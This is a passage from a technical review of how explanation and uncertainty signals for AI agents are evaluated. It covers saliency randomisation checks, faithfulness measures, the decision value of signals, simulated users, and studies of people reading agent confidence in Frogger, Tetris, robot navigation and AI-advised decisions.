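Suppose a truck delivers on 90% of dry days and 50% of wet ones, and half the days are wet. The arithmetic is the same as for the two models that forecast 90% and 50%. While the weather is hidden, the observational variance is 0.16 and the inherent variance is 0.68. If the truck observes dry weather, the observational part falls to 0 and the inherent part to 0.36, so the weather's credit is 0.16 for the first and 0.32 for the second. On a wet day, the inherent part rises to 1, so the weather's credit for that part is −0.32.

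The method also explains belief uncertainty, the entropy of the agent's belief about the hidden squares. This entropy includes uncertainty about differences between boards that don't affect the return.

Farhadyar and colleagues tested the method on tic-tac-toe, which has 9 squares and 512 combinations of visible and hidden ones, and on a 4 × 4 version of Minesweeper, which has 65,536. They searched every possible course of each game to get exact values, and measured how well the estimated values ranked the squares on each board. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. They compared EXPOSURE with two alternatives, a second network that imitates an ordinary agent and an agent trained on hidden squares without a separate belief. The tic-tac-toe results were:

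| Quantity explained | Random opponent: EXPOSURE | Best alternative | Strong opponent: EXPOSURE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Observational uncertainty | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Inherent uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Belief uncertainty | 0.76 | – | 0.56 | – |

In Minesweeper, EXPOSURE's correlations were 0.80 for expected return and 0.82 for inherent uncertainty, compared with 0.68 on each for the best alternative. Its correlation for belief uncertainty, which the alternatives can't explain, was 0.59. EXPOSURE was also the most accurate on observational uncertainty.

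This is good evidence that EXPOSURE is more faithful than the alternatives, although with a correlation of 0.42, many squares are still ranked in the wrong order. The exact values for return and for both parts of the variance take the agent's own predictions as given, so they test whether the method divides a prediction correctly among the squares, not whether the prediction is right. The Minesweeper agent won 75.5% of games, compared with 87.9% for perfect play, so it made mistakes that a faithful explanation might reproduce.

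The researchers state three limits. The method doesn't cover epistemic uncertainty, so an agent with little training could produce a map that shows no sign of its inexperience. Rank agreement doesn't show calibration, because if the network underestimated every variance by a factor of ten, the squares would keep the same order and the correlation would not change. Exact values are available only for small problems. Larger ones, such as the StarCraft II study with its 529 features and about 10¹⁵⁹ combinations, need tests of faithfulness that work without exact values.

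### Randomisation checks

Researchers can test an explanation method without participants by damaging the model on purpose and checking whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this for methods that highlight the parts of an image most relevant to a classifier's output. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and in a separate test trained a network on images with shuffled labels. If the highlighting stays the same, it can't be showing what the original network learned.

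Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps after the researchers randomized the network's weights. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed the randomization test. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero when the researchers kept the signs of the values.

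Researchers later questioned how much the checks can show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* repeated them on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that conclusions from images did not carry over directly to text.

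Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that random noise gets excellent scores on randomisation tests. Two independent noise maps differ completely, so the test registers a large change even though neither map contains information about the model. A faithful map may also have to stay partly the same after randomisation. If the lower layers of a network filter out the sky in a photograph, the layers above can't respond to it whatever their weights, so the sky should remain unmarked. Another test blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured the effect on the output. On that test, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient methods that had outscored it on randomisation.

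Randomising a model's weights can expose an explanation method that ignores the model, because its explanations won't change. But a better score on this check doesn't mean a more faithful explanation. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) adapts the check to methods that attach an uncertainty to each explanation. That uncertainty should rise as more layers are randomised. For an agent, a researcher could randomise the policy's weights and see whether the features used to explain its Confidence change.

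### Conflicting measures of faithfulness, and stability

Tests that remove features can give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares two common ones. *Sufficiency* keeps only the features an explanation selects and checks whether the model's output stays about the same. *Comprehensiveness* removes those features and checks whether the output falls.

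Suppose a truck's policy turns left with probability 0.9. Two sensors, A and B, both detect the bandit on the right. The policy adds 0.6 to the probability if at least one of them works, 0.2 if the map is available, and 0.1 in any case. One explanation selects sensor A and another selects the map:

| Explanation | Output with only this feature | Output without it | Sufficiency loss | Comprehensiveness |
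|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Map | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Sensor A does better on sufficiency, where a lower loss is better, and the map does better on comprehensiveness, where a higher score is better. Neither test contains an error. Sensor A contributes more on its own, but removing it changes nothing because sensor B detects the same bandit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers must justify their choice of measure by what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. For example, a designer who wants to know which single part could fail without harm needs comprehensiveness.

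Some researchers also test the measures themselves. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) made explanations progressively more random and checked whether the faithfulness scores fell. Only SURF, the measure the paper proposes, passed.

Stability is easier to measure, but it has to be tested under the right changes. For an uncertainty signal, a researcher might retrain the agent from a different random start and check whether the signal is still low on the same tasks. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares explanations across many models that perform about equally well. Explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single case, varied less between models than those from SHAP. That alone doesn't make LIME better, because equally accurate models may rely on different features, and faithful explanations should then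 differ. An explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable but would fail a randomisation check.

### What a signal is worth to an ideal user

To value the information in a signal, a researcher has to specify a decision. Suppose a user earns 1 if she delegates a task and the agent succeeds, loses 1 if it fails, and gets 0 if she doesn't delegate. The agent succeeds on 60% of tasks overall. Its signal is "high" for two thirds of tasks, and it succeeds on 70% of those. For the rest, its signal is "low" and it succeeds on 40%.

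| User's behaviour | Calculation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always delegates | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Delegates only when the signal is "high" | ⅔ × (0.7 − 0.3) | 0.267 |
| Also refuses 30% of "high" tasks at random | 0.7 × 0.267 | 0.187 |

An ideal user gains 0.067 per task from the signal. If she also refuses a quarter of the "high" tasks, she loses that whole benefit, and if she refuses 30%, she earns less than someone who has no signal and always delegates. More generally, a user who refuses a share r of "high" tasks and delegates a share d of "low" ones gains from the signal only when 4r + d is below 1.

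The ideal payoff has a general formula, which *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) writes for any signal V:

R(V) = E_v[max_d E(payoff of decision d | V = v)]

For each value of the signal, the ideal user picks the decision with the highest expected payoff, and R(V) is the average of these payoffs over the signal's values. The signal's worth is R(V) minus the highest expected payoff without the signal, here 0.267 − 0.20 = 0.067.

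A signal can predict success without improving a user's decisions about what to delegate. If the agent completed 63% of "high" tasks and 54% of "low" ones, its overall success rate would still be 60%. The AUROC would be 0.54, slightly better than chance, compared with 0.64 for the original signal. But both success rates are above the break-even point of 50%, so an ideal user would delegate every task whatever the signal. This depends on the payoffs. If a failure lost her 1.3 instead of 1, the break-even point would be 56.5%. She should then delegate only the "high" tasks, and the same signal would raise her expected payoff by about 0.02 per task.

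It also depends on what else the user knows. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, distinguish the value of a signal on its own from its marginal value, which is what it adds to the user's own information. The marginal value can be larger. Suppose the 63% and 54% are averages over dry and wet days, which are equally common whatever the signal:

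| | Dry | Wet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" signal | 69% | 57% | 63% |
| "Low" signal | 68% | 40% | 54% |
| All tasks | 68.7% | 51.3% | 60% |

Neither the signal nor the weather alone would change a decision, but a user who knows both should refuse the "low" tasks on wet days, which raises her average payoff from 0.20 to 0.233. To rule out any benefit from the signal, a researcher therefore has to account for the user's other information as well as the task and the payoffs.

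The marginal value can also be smaller, and a person may misuse a signal that overlaps with what she already knows. Suppose the odds of success are 60 to 40, and a rain forecast multiplies them by 0.75. The chance of success is then 53%, and she should delegate. If the agent's signal already includes the forecast and she counts it again, she gets 46% and refuses. Amin and colleagues call this double-counting correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, a weak AI system whose information overlaps moderately with the user's makes her decisions worse, while a sufficiently capable one improves them. Experiments are needed to measure how often real users double-count in this way.

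*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation calculated from a model's inputs and output adds nothing for an ideal user who already has both, because she could work out the same information herself. The same applies to a truck's Confidence if the user sees the same state as the truck and knows how often it succeeds there. In such cases, any benefit must come from making up for the limits of real users, who may overlook something or be unable to combine what they see. A calculation that assumes an ideal user leaves out these limits, which is why the last two claims need participants.

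Researchers can also use data to estimate the ceiling, which is the payoff from ideal use of all the information. In an example with hospital records and chest X-rays, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ideal use of all the information would raise the payoff by about 0.12, or 25% of the baseline. Each of four types of explanation contained far less information on its own, so a physician would still need the patient's data to get close to the ceiling.

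The estimate needs enough data. In the delegation example, 12 successes in 30 "low" tasks would give a success rate of 40%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 58%, so the researcher couldn't tell whether to advise users to refuse those tasks. With detailed signals such as images, almost every case is unique, and a program can appear to predict perfectly by memorising the outcomes. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and calculate the value on data held back from the grouping.

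### Simulated users

A simulated user goes a step further by learning the task from the information that participants would see. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call their version SimEvals. It has three steps:

1. The researcher builds a set of questions with known answers. Each question contains exactly what a participant would see, such as a person's details, a model's output and an explanation.
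2. She trains a machine-learning model on some of the questions and answers. This model is the simulated user.
3. She tests it on new questions. She repeats the process for each type of explanation and compares the scores.

A researcher could test a delegation signal by training one simulated user on task descriptions and outcomes, and another on the same data plus the signal. If the second does no better on new tasks, the signal probably adds little.

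Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested Anchors, which gives rules under which a model's output rarely changes, and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature. For the first two tasks, the table gives the simulated users' results after 16 training examples, about as many as the people had. In the third task, each question covered 1,000 records.

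| Task | Information | Simulated user | People (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a model's output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Predict whether raising a feature raises the output | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
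| Detect a fault in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Model output only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

In the second and third tasks, the researchers recruited 20 online workers for each condition. The explanations that clearly helped the simulated user also helped people, and the rest made no significant difference. LIME was the best choice in one task and of little use in the other, and the simulation reflected this difference. It did not predict people's accuracy, which was between 7 and 36 points lower than the simulated user's.

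The evidence from the first task is weaker. The human results come from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), in which participants studied examples with explanations and then predicted the output for new cases without them. But the simulated user had an explanation for every test case, and a LIME explanation can largely reveal the output. The human figures also combine two kinds of test on the same data, and the simulated user performed only one of them.

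A simulated user trained on correct answers also can't show whether people would misunderstand the signals. Suppose a designer accidentally swaps the labels in the delegation example, so that "high" marks the tasks with a 40% success rate. The simulated user would learn the real meaning from the outcomes and do as well as before. A person who took the labels literally would delegate only the tasks with the 40% success rate and average −0.067. A simulated user would also get the same score from a clear chart and a confusing one if both contained the same numbers. Chen and colleagues therefore present SimEvals as a way to choose what to test on people.

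Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried the method on a professional task. In an earlier experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, fraud analysts had reviewed online purchases with the help of a model's fraud score. In some conditions they also saw the six features that mattered most to the score, according to one of three explanation methods. The outcome measure was the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, so lower is better. The brackets show 90% intervals:

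| Information | Simulated users | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9.7% (4.7–12.7) | 9.2% (6.8–11.2) |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% (5.4–8.7) | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 8.1% (5.2–10.5) | 9.7% (7.8–11.6) |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% (6.1–13.1) | 11.6% (8.7–14.5) |

No explanation made a significant difference to analysts or simulated users, and Martin and colleagues count this as agreement. But the intervals are wide, and two experiments too small to detect an effect will both show no significant difference, whether or not the effect exists. The averages also moved in opposite directions with TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP, where simulated users lost less than with the score only and analysts lost slightly more.

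The simulated users also did not reproduce individual decisions well. Their outputs predicted which transactions an analyst would call fraudulent with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.73, about the same as the fraud score alone (0.70 to 0.73). The simulation therefore captured little about the analysts beyond their tendency to agree with the score.

### Assumptions about how people reason

A researcher can simulate users who are meant to reason as people do, then choose the information that suits those simulated users best. Whether it also suits real people depends on whether they reason that way. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, using summaries that show what an agent does in a few selected situations. The user has to predict what the agent does in others.

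They considered two ways to make such predictions. With *imitation*, the user finds the most similar situation in the summary and predicts the same action. With *goal inference*, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, she infers the agent's goal and predicts what it would do to reach it. They produced one type of summary for each method, and in simulations a summary usually worked best with the method it was designed for. On the test questions they later gave to people, simulated users with matching summaries were right 67% to 100% of the time, and those with the wrong type 11% to 33%.

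Then 147 people did the task. In a disguised simulation of HIV treatment, 78% of them described something like imitation and one person described goal inference. People with the imitation summary predicted 45% of actions correctly, compared with 33% for the other summary and 25% for guessing. This fits the simulation's prediction, although the gap was much smaller.

The prediction failed in a grid of coloured tiles. People scored 38% with one summary and 37% with the other, where guessing would give 20%. About 27% described goal inference, 15% described imitation, and the remaining answers were too vague to classify. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours mattered. Neither simulated user could make that mistake, because screen position was not among their inputs.

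A later paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes choosing examples based on what the user currently believes about the agent's goals. This could help account for differences between users, but it still assumes that users update their beliefs as the model predicts.

A language model could also stand in for the participant. The researcher would describe the experiment to the model, show it the signal and ask for a decision. Its decisions could depend on wording and layout, which SimEvals leave out, but they would need to be validated against people's actual choices. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that matching people's overall behaviour is not enough to show that a language model explains their decisions, and that anyone making that claim must first specify what the model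 gets right, such as people's preferences, the rule they follow or the information they use.

In the delegation example, the user who refuses every "low" task and 30% of "high" ones refuses 53% of tasks overall and earns 0.187. A simulated participant that refused 53% of tasks at random would match her refusal rate but earn only 0.093. To validate the simulated participant, a researcher would have to compare its decisions with people's separately for "high" and "low" tasks, preferably in an experiment whose results could not have been in the language model's training data.

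### The case for computational studies

Computational studies can test far more conditions than experiments with people. Lage and colleagues simulated three domains with many combinations of settings and 75 random restarts for each, but their experiments with people covered two domains and one summary of each type. Researchers can also make an agent fail thousands of times in a simulator without putting anyone at risk.

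Other researchers can repeat and vary a study that has no participants. The debate over randomisation checks progressed because later groups could run the same methods on new tasks and on text, and could treat signs differently. They didn't have to recruit a comparable group of people or worry that participants had learned from the first experiment.

Knowing the most that users could gain from a signal also helps a researcher decide whether an experiment is worth running. In the delegation example, users could gain at most 0.067 per task. Even if everyone used the signal perfectly, a researcher comparing the average payoffs of one group with the signal and one without would need about 2,750 independent decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. With the weaker signal, users who know nothing else about the tasks could gain nothing, so the experiment would not be worth running.

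A screen can also reject a useful candidate. An explanation that adds no information for an ideal user may still help a tired supervisor notice a blocked road on a crowded display. A low score from a simulated user is therefore a good reason to test other candidates first. Only a ceiling of zero, calculated with the user's other information included, rules out a benefit from the signal's information about the outcome.

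## What people conclude when shown uncertainty signals

Before their StarCraft II and Hopper studies, Sequeira and Gervasio tested an earlier version of their framework with people. Their experiment, published in 2020, measured whether short video clips help viewers judge how well an agent plays the game Frogger. The player moves a frog across a busy road, then across a river by jumping from log to log, to reach a lilypad. A level is complete when two frogs have reached lilypads, and the cars and logs move faster in the next one. A game ends after three lost lives or 300 moves.

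### Three agents and eleven kinds of video

The researchers built three agents whose strengths and weaknesses they knew in advance. They tuned the first for high performance. The second sees cars from much further away, which makes it so cautious that it often runs out of moves. The third loses 10,000 points for falling into the river, twice the 5,000 it would gain at a lilypad, so it learned to stay out of the river altogether. After 2,000 training games, each agent played 2,000 test games:

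| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost per game | Main cause of lost lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 4.6 ± 0.7 | 1.73 | Falling into the river (69%) |
| Far-sighted | 2.0 ± 0.4 | 2.16 | Running out of moves (70%) |
| Afraid of water | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 3.00 | Cars (60%) |

A program then selected moments from the test games. It counted a situation as uncertain if the agent had spread its choices evenly over the actions there, as measured by the same normalised entropy that the later toolkit converts into Confidence. It counted a situation as favourable if the agent valued it at least as highly as every situation that could follow.

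Six kinds of video each showed one type of moment: certain, uncertain, frequent, infrequent, favourable or unfavourable. Three kinds mixed opposites, such as certain and uncertain moments. Another showed one clip of each of the six types, and the last showed a single longer sequence that went from an unfavourable situation to a favourable one. Most videos contained four clips of about five seconds each.

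The researchers recruited 82 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. They excluded five who failed most of a quiz about the rules or finished in under six minutes, leaving 77. Each participant saw six of the eleven kinds of video, so about 42 people judged each kind. The three agents' videos appeared side by side, without scores, levels or remaining lives. The instructions called the agents "players" so that participants would think of human beings.

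Viewers marked the areas where each player spent the most time and the areas where it needed practice. They also rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help to improve, both on a five-point scale.

### How close the judgements came

For each agent, the researchers rescaled the ratings and the real results to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the two distributions. They paired the rating for advanced levels with the average level reached, and the rating for needing help with the lives lost. They also compared the agents with each other, by checking whether the ratings divided among the three in the same way as the results did. In both comparisons, 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest possible difference. The table leaves out the agent that is afraid of water, whose figures need separate treatment:

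| Clips shown | Tuned agent: levels | Tuned agent: help | Far-sighted agent: levels | Far-sighted agent: help | All three compared: levels | All three compared: help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
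| Infrequent | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| One of each type | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One long sequence | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Sequeira and Gervasio report that viewers who saw only uncertain moments underestimated the tuned agent. But the same viewers judged the three agents' relative ability to reach advanced levels almost correctly, with a distance of 0.04. These clips would have helped a supervisor choose between the agents, but might have led a supervisor to reject the tuned agent when deciding whether it was good enough.

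Mixing certain and uncertain moments greatly improved judgements of how much help the tuned agent needed, but made comparisons of levels worse than showing either type alone. Frequent moments led to the best comparisons of levels and the worst comparisons of the need for help, while infrequent moments did almost the reverse. The researchers conclude that no single type of clip works for every agent and every question.

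Viewers who saw one clip of each type also did poorly at comparing the agents' levels, and they were the least confident in their answers. The researchers suspect that the variety confused them. Half of those clips showed rare, uncertain or unfavourable moments, which may also have made the agents look worse than they were.

The small differences in the table may be due to chance. The researchers showed that the kind of video changed people's ratings of every agent (p < 0.01), but they did not test whether one kind made the ratings more accurate than another.

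### A distance that is large whatever people answer

For the agent that is afraid of water, the distance was 0.98 or 0.99 for every kind of video and both ratings. The formula would give nearly the same result if viewers had been right, so these values don't show that they severely misjudged the agent.

The researchers treated the ratings and the results as normal distributions and used the Hellinger distance. If the two averages are equal, it depends only on the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂:

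H = √(1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)))

This agent's distances can't show whether viewers misjudged it, because its results did not vary. It reached level 1 and lost three lives in every one of its 2,000 games. Even when the viewers' average rating is exactly right, the distance grows as the results vary less than the ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, the distance is 0 when the results have the same standard deviation, 0.62 when theirs is 0.05, 0.85 at 0.01 and 0.95 at 0.001. It approaches 1 as the variation in results disappears.

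The comparison between agents avoids this problem because it uses only averages, but it still shows some misjudgement. Viewers made large errors after unfavourable clips and, when rating the need for help, after frequent clips too. The researchers attribute these errors partly to the agent that is afraid of water.

The question about practice has a different flaw. The researchers based the correct answer on the number of deaths in each area and left out lives lost by running out of moves. They write that the agent that is afraid of water had the most difficulty jumping onto the logs, but it never entered the river and so never died there, which means that by this standard it needed no practice there. A viewer who noticed the difficulty and marked the river would have made the answers less accurate by this standard. The standard also leaves out 70% of the lives that the far-sighted agent lost.

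### How far the Frogger result reaches

Participants watched clips that a program had chosen by uncertainty, but they saw no uncertainty values and got no explanation of the choice. The experiment therefore can't show whether people understand a Confidence score on a screen.

A clip of an "uncertain" moment may show an agent that is no longer uncertain, because the program counted actions from the training games as well as the test games. An agent deliberately tries different actions during training, but in the test games it nearly always took its preferred one. Much of the recorded spread in actions must therefore come from training.

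None of the eleven kinds of video used randomly selected clips, so it is unknown whether choosing clips by uncertainty helped. Any 20 seconds of play might have worked as well. Sequeira and Gervasio describe an earlier Pac-Man experiment by Amir and Amir that did include baseline methods. In that experiment, people judged the agents' relative performance better when they watched clips of moments where the choice of action mattered most.

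The Frogger agents were also simple. Each learned a table of values and met between 194 and 390 distinct situations. SRI's later agents use neural networks, and their measures have different formulas, so the Frogger result doesn't validate those measures. Participants rated the players but never chose whether to let one play, so they made no decision that depended on being right.

### Trainers who watched a learning agent's uncertainty

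In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), people saw an agent's uncertainty values directly. They trained the agent to play Tetris by pressing one key to approve of a move and another to disapprove. The agent learned to predict this feedback and chose the move for which it expected the most approval.

Sixteen trainers saw only the game. Nineteen also saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty, and another 16 saw a bar chart of the number of lines it had cleared in each game. They could train the agent as often as they liked for a week.

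The uncertainty score measured how far the current situation was from the three nearest ones in which the trainer had already given feedback:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

If these distances are 10, 20 and 40, U is 17.5. Once the trainer gives feedback on the current situation, the distances become 0, 10 and 20, and U falls to 6. Approval and disapproval have the same effect on U, so a trainer can lower it with feedback that teaches the agent to play badly.

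| | No chart | Uncertainty chart | Performance chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in training time | – | 1.3 times longer | 2.2 times longer |
| Increase in feedback | – | 3.9 times more | 1.7 times more |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 645.1 | 1,241.8 |

Trainers who saw either chart put in more effort, and those who saw the uncertainty chart gave the most feedback. The agents trained with the uncertainty chart cleared 30% fewer lines than those trained without a chart, while the agents trained with the performance chart cleared 34% more. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.24 and p = 0.27). According to the abstract, however, performance increased only with the performance chart. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the uncertainty chart made people work harder, with no sign that the extra work improved the agent.

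Li and colleagues suspected that the chart had distracted trainers from the game. To test this, they took the feedback of trainers who had seen no chart and added random approval or disapproval in 25% of the situations where those trainers had given no feedback. Agents that learned from the altered data ended with about the same performance and average uncertainty as those in the uncertainty group. However, a rate of 50% fitted the uncertainty figures better after the first 400 moves. Distraction is therefore a plausible explanation, but the simulation can't show what the trainers were thinking.

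The researchers summarise their results with the management saying "you get what you measure". For uncertainty signals, the danger is greatest when the user can change the number directly. It is smaller for a supervisor who only reads a forecast before dispatching a truck, because the supervisor can't directly lower the forecast's uncertainty.

### Robots that report their own confidence

In Israelsen and Ahmed's delivery-truck experiment, the truck could rate how well it expected the trip to go, the quality of its route planning, or both, on a short scale. According to McGinley and Ahmed, either report had a strong positive effect on the supervisors' scores. The effect on the trust they expressed was weaker, and they decided no faster. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), a later summary of the same line of research, reports the significant improvement for the group that saw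 both reports.

A supervisor does best by holding the truck back when its chance of delivery is below 37.5%. A report that made her more willing to send the truck, whatever the chance of delivery, would raise her trust but could lower her score.

Participants had more control in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022). The 155 people, recruited online, guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. At any time, they could drive the robot themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored. Craters ended the task, and debris could push the robot off course when it was driving itself.

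Participants started each task with 5 points towards a cash bonus. They lost all 5 if they failed, 3 if they gave up, and 0.1 for each manual move. If the robot has probability p of arriving on its own, letting it drive leaves 5p points on average. Giving up leaves 2, so letting the robot drive is better than giving up when p is above 40%. A safe manual drive of 30 moves also leaves 2 points.

Before some tasks, participants saw a sentence above the map rating the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, from "very bad" to "very good". The program based this rating on 100 simulated runs of the task for one group and picked it at random for the other. Every participant also did a set of tasks with no confidence report. Separately, the researchers gave some participants a robot that followed its planned route and others a robot that moved at random half the time.

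Participants had fewer failures and abandoned more tasks with informed reports than with no report. The difference in outcomes was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the test treated 904 tasks as independent although each participant did about eight, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. The researchers call the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic gives a value of about 0.15.

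The outcome test also left out the tasks with random reports, so it can't separate the value of accurate information from the effect of seeing any warning, which might make people more cautious. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* states that two further experiments, one with random reports for comparison and one with a physical robot, had similar findings to the truck study.

Self-reported trust rose slightly with informed reports, but not significantly (p = 0.06 for the robot's capability and p = 0.25 for its reliability). The robot's driving had a much larger effect. Participants rated the robot that kept to its route about one standard deviation higher on both measures.

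The clearest result is that participants let the robot do significantly more of the driving after "good" or "very good" reports than after "bad" or "very bad" ones. Conlon and colleagues point out that participants tended to do this whether or not the reports were accurate. The researchers measured control as the robot's moves minus the person's, divided by their total. If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6, the result is (24 − 6) / 30 = 0.6.

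The reports can therefore do harm as easily as good. If a robot reports "good" confidence on tasks where it succeeds 30% of the time, a participant who lets it drive earns 1.5 points on average, but would have earned 2 by giving up at once. Participants saw only about four tasks with reports, so they had little chance to discover that a report was unreliable. People who work with the same robot for months might learn to ignore its unreliable reports.

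Even the informed reports may have been wrong for some robots. The paper describes simulations that used the planned route, and it mentions no adjustment for the robots that moved at random half the time. If there was none, their reported chances would have been too high. The printed formula for the score is also doubtful, because it can't produce the negative values that correspond to "bad" and "very bad". The software presumably used a different version.

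In both experiments with robots, people received the reports before the task began. Conlon and colleagues' 2023 algorithm updates the forecast during a task. They expect this to improve operators' decisions and reduce their workload, but left a study with people as a next step.

### Confidence beside an AI system's advice

More research concerns AI systems that advise on single cases, where the user decides whether to accept each answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants used a model's predictions to judge whether people earned more than a certain income. Participants who saw the model's confidence in each prediction relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final answers were no more accurate than without this information.

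Both results can hold at once. Suppose the model is right in 90% of the cases where it is confident and 60% of the others. A participant who sees these figures sensibly relies on her own judgement in the uncertain cases. If she is also right in 60% of them, her accuracy stays the same. It improves only if she does better than the model on those cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people need knowledge of their own that can make up for the model's errors.

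Readers often see a language model's explanation but no numerical confidence level, so they infer its confidence from the text. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. People who saw the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

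The model's internal confidence predicted its accuracy better than readers' estimates did, but its ordinary explanations did not convey that confidence. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

These experiments used questions with short answers. Someone reviewing a coding agent's patch must judge hundreds of lines of code and a confident description of them, so it may be even harder to estimate from the text how likely the patch is to work.

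### Calibrated confidence and a user's own information

Accurate confidence can also fail to help a user who reasons well. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a rational decision-maker who sees a system's calibrated confidence and also has information of her own should, in some situations, trust the system less when its confidence is higher. She is unlikely to discover this policy because it conflicts with the ordinary meaning of confidence.

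The delivery game can illustrate the problem. Suppose the truck states a 70% chance of success for 100 trips and a 50% chance for another 100. The supervisor also looks at each route and decides whether it seems safe or risky:

| Truck's statement | Route seems safe | Route seems risky | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80 trips, 80% succeed | 20 trips, 30% succeed | 70% succeed |
| 50% | 25 trips, 80% succeed | 75 trips, 40% succeed | 50% succeed |

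The truck is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of trips succeed when it is 70% confident and 50% succeed when it is 50% confident. But on routes that seem risky, it does worse when it is more confident. This could happen if the supervisor knows about a hazard missing from the truck's map. When the truck is confident on a risky route, it has often overlooked the hazard, whereas when it is less confident, it has usually detected the hazard and planned around it.

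The break-even chance is 37.5%, so when a route seems risky to her, she should hold the truck back if it states 70% confidence and send it if it states 50%. Over the 200 trips, this earns 43 points, compared with 40 for sending every truck and 39.25 for holding back on every route that seems risky. If she assumes that higher confidence is always better news and holds back on risky-seeming routes only when the truck states 50%, she earns 36.25, which is less than if she had ignored her own impression and sent every truck.

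The user has already read the probabilities correctly, so more training in how to read them would not solve this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez propose that the confidence values meet a condition they call alignment. Among cases where the user's own confidence is the same, success must not become less likely as the system's confidence rises. If this holds, there is always a best policy in which she trusts the system more when it is more confident.

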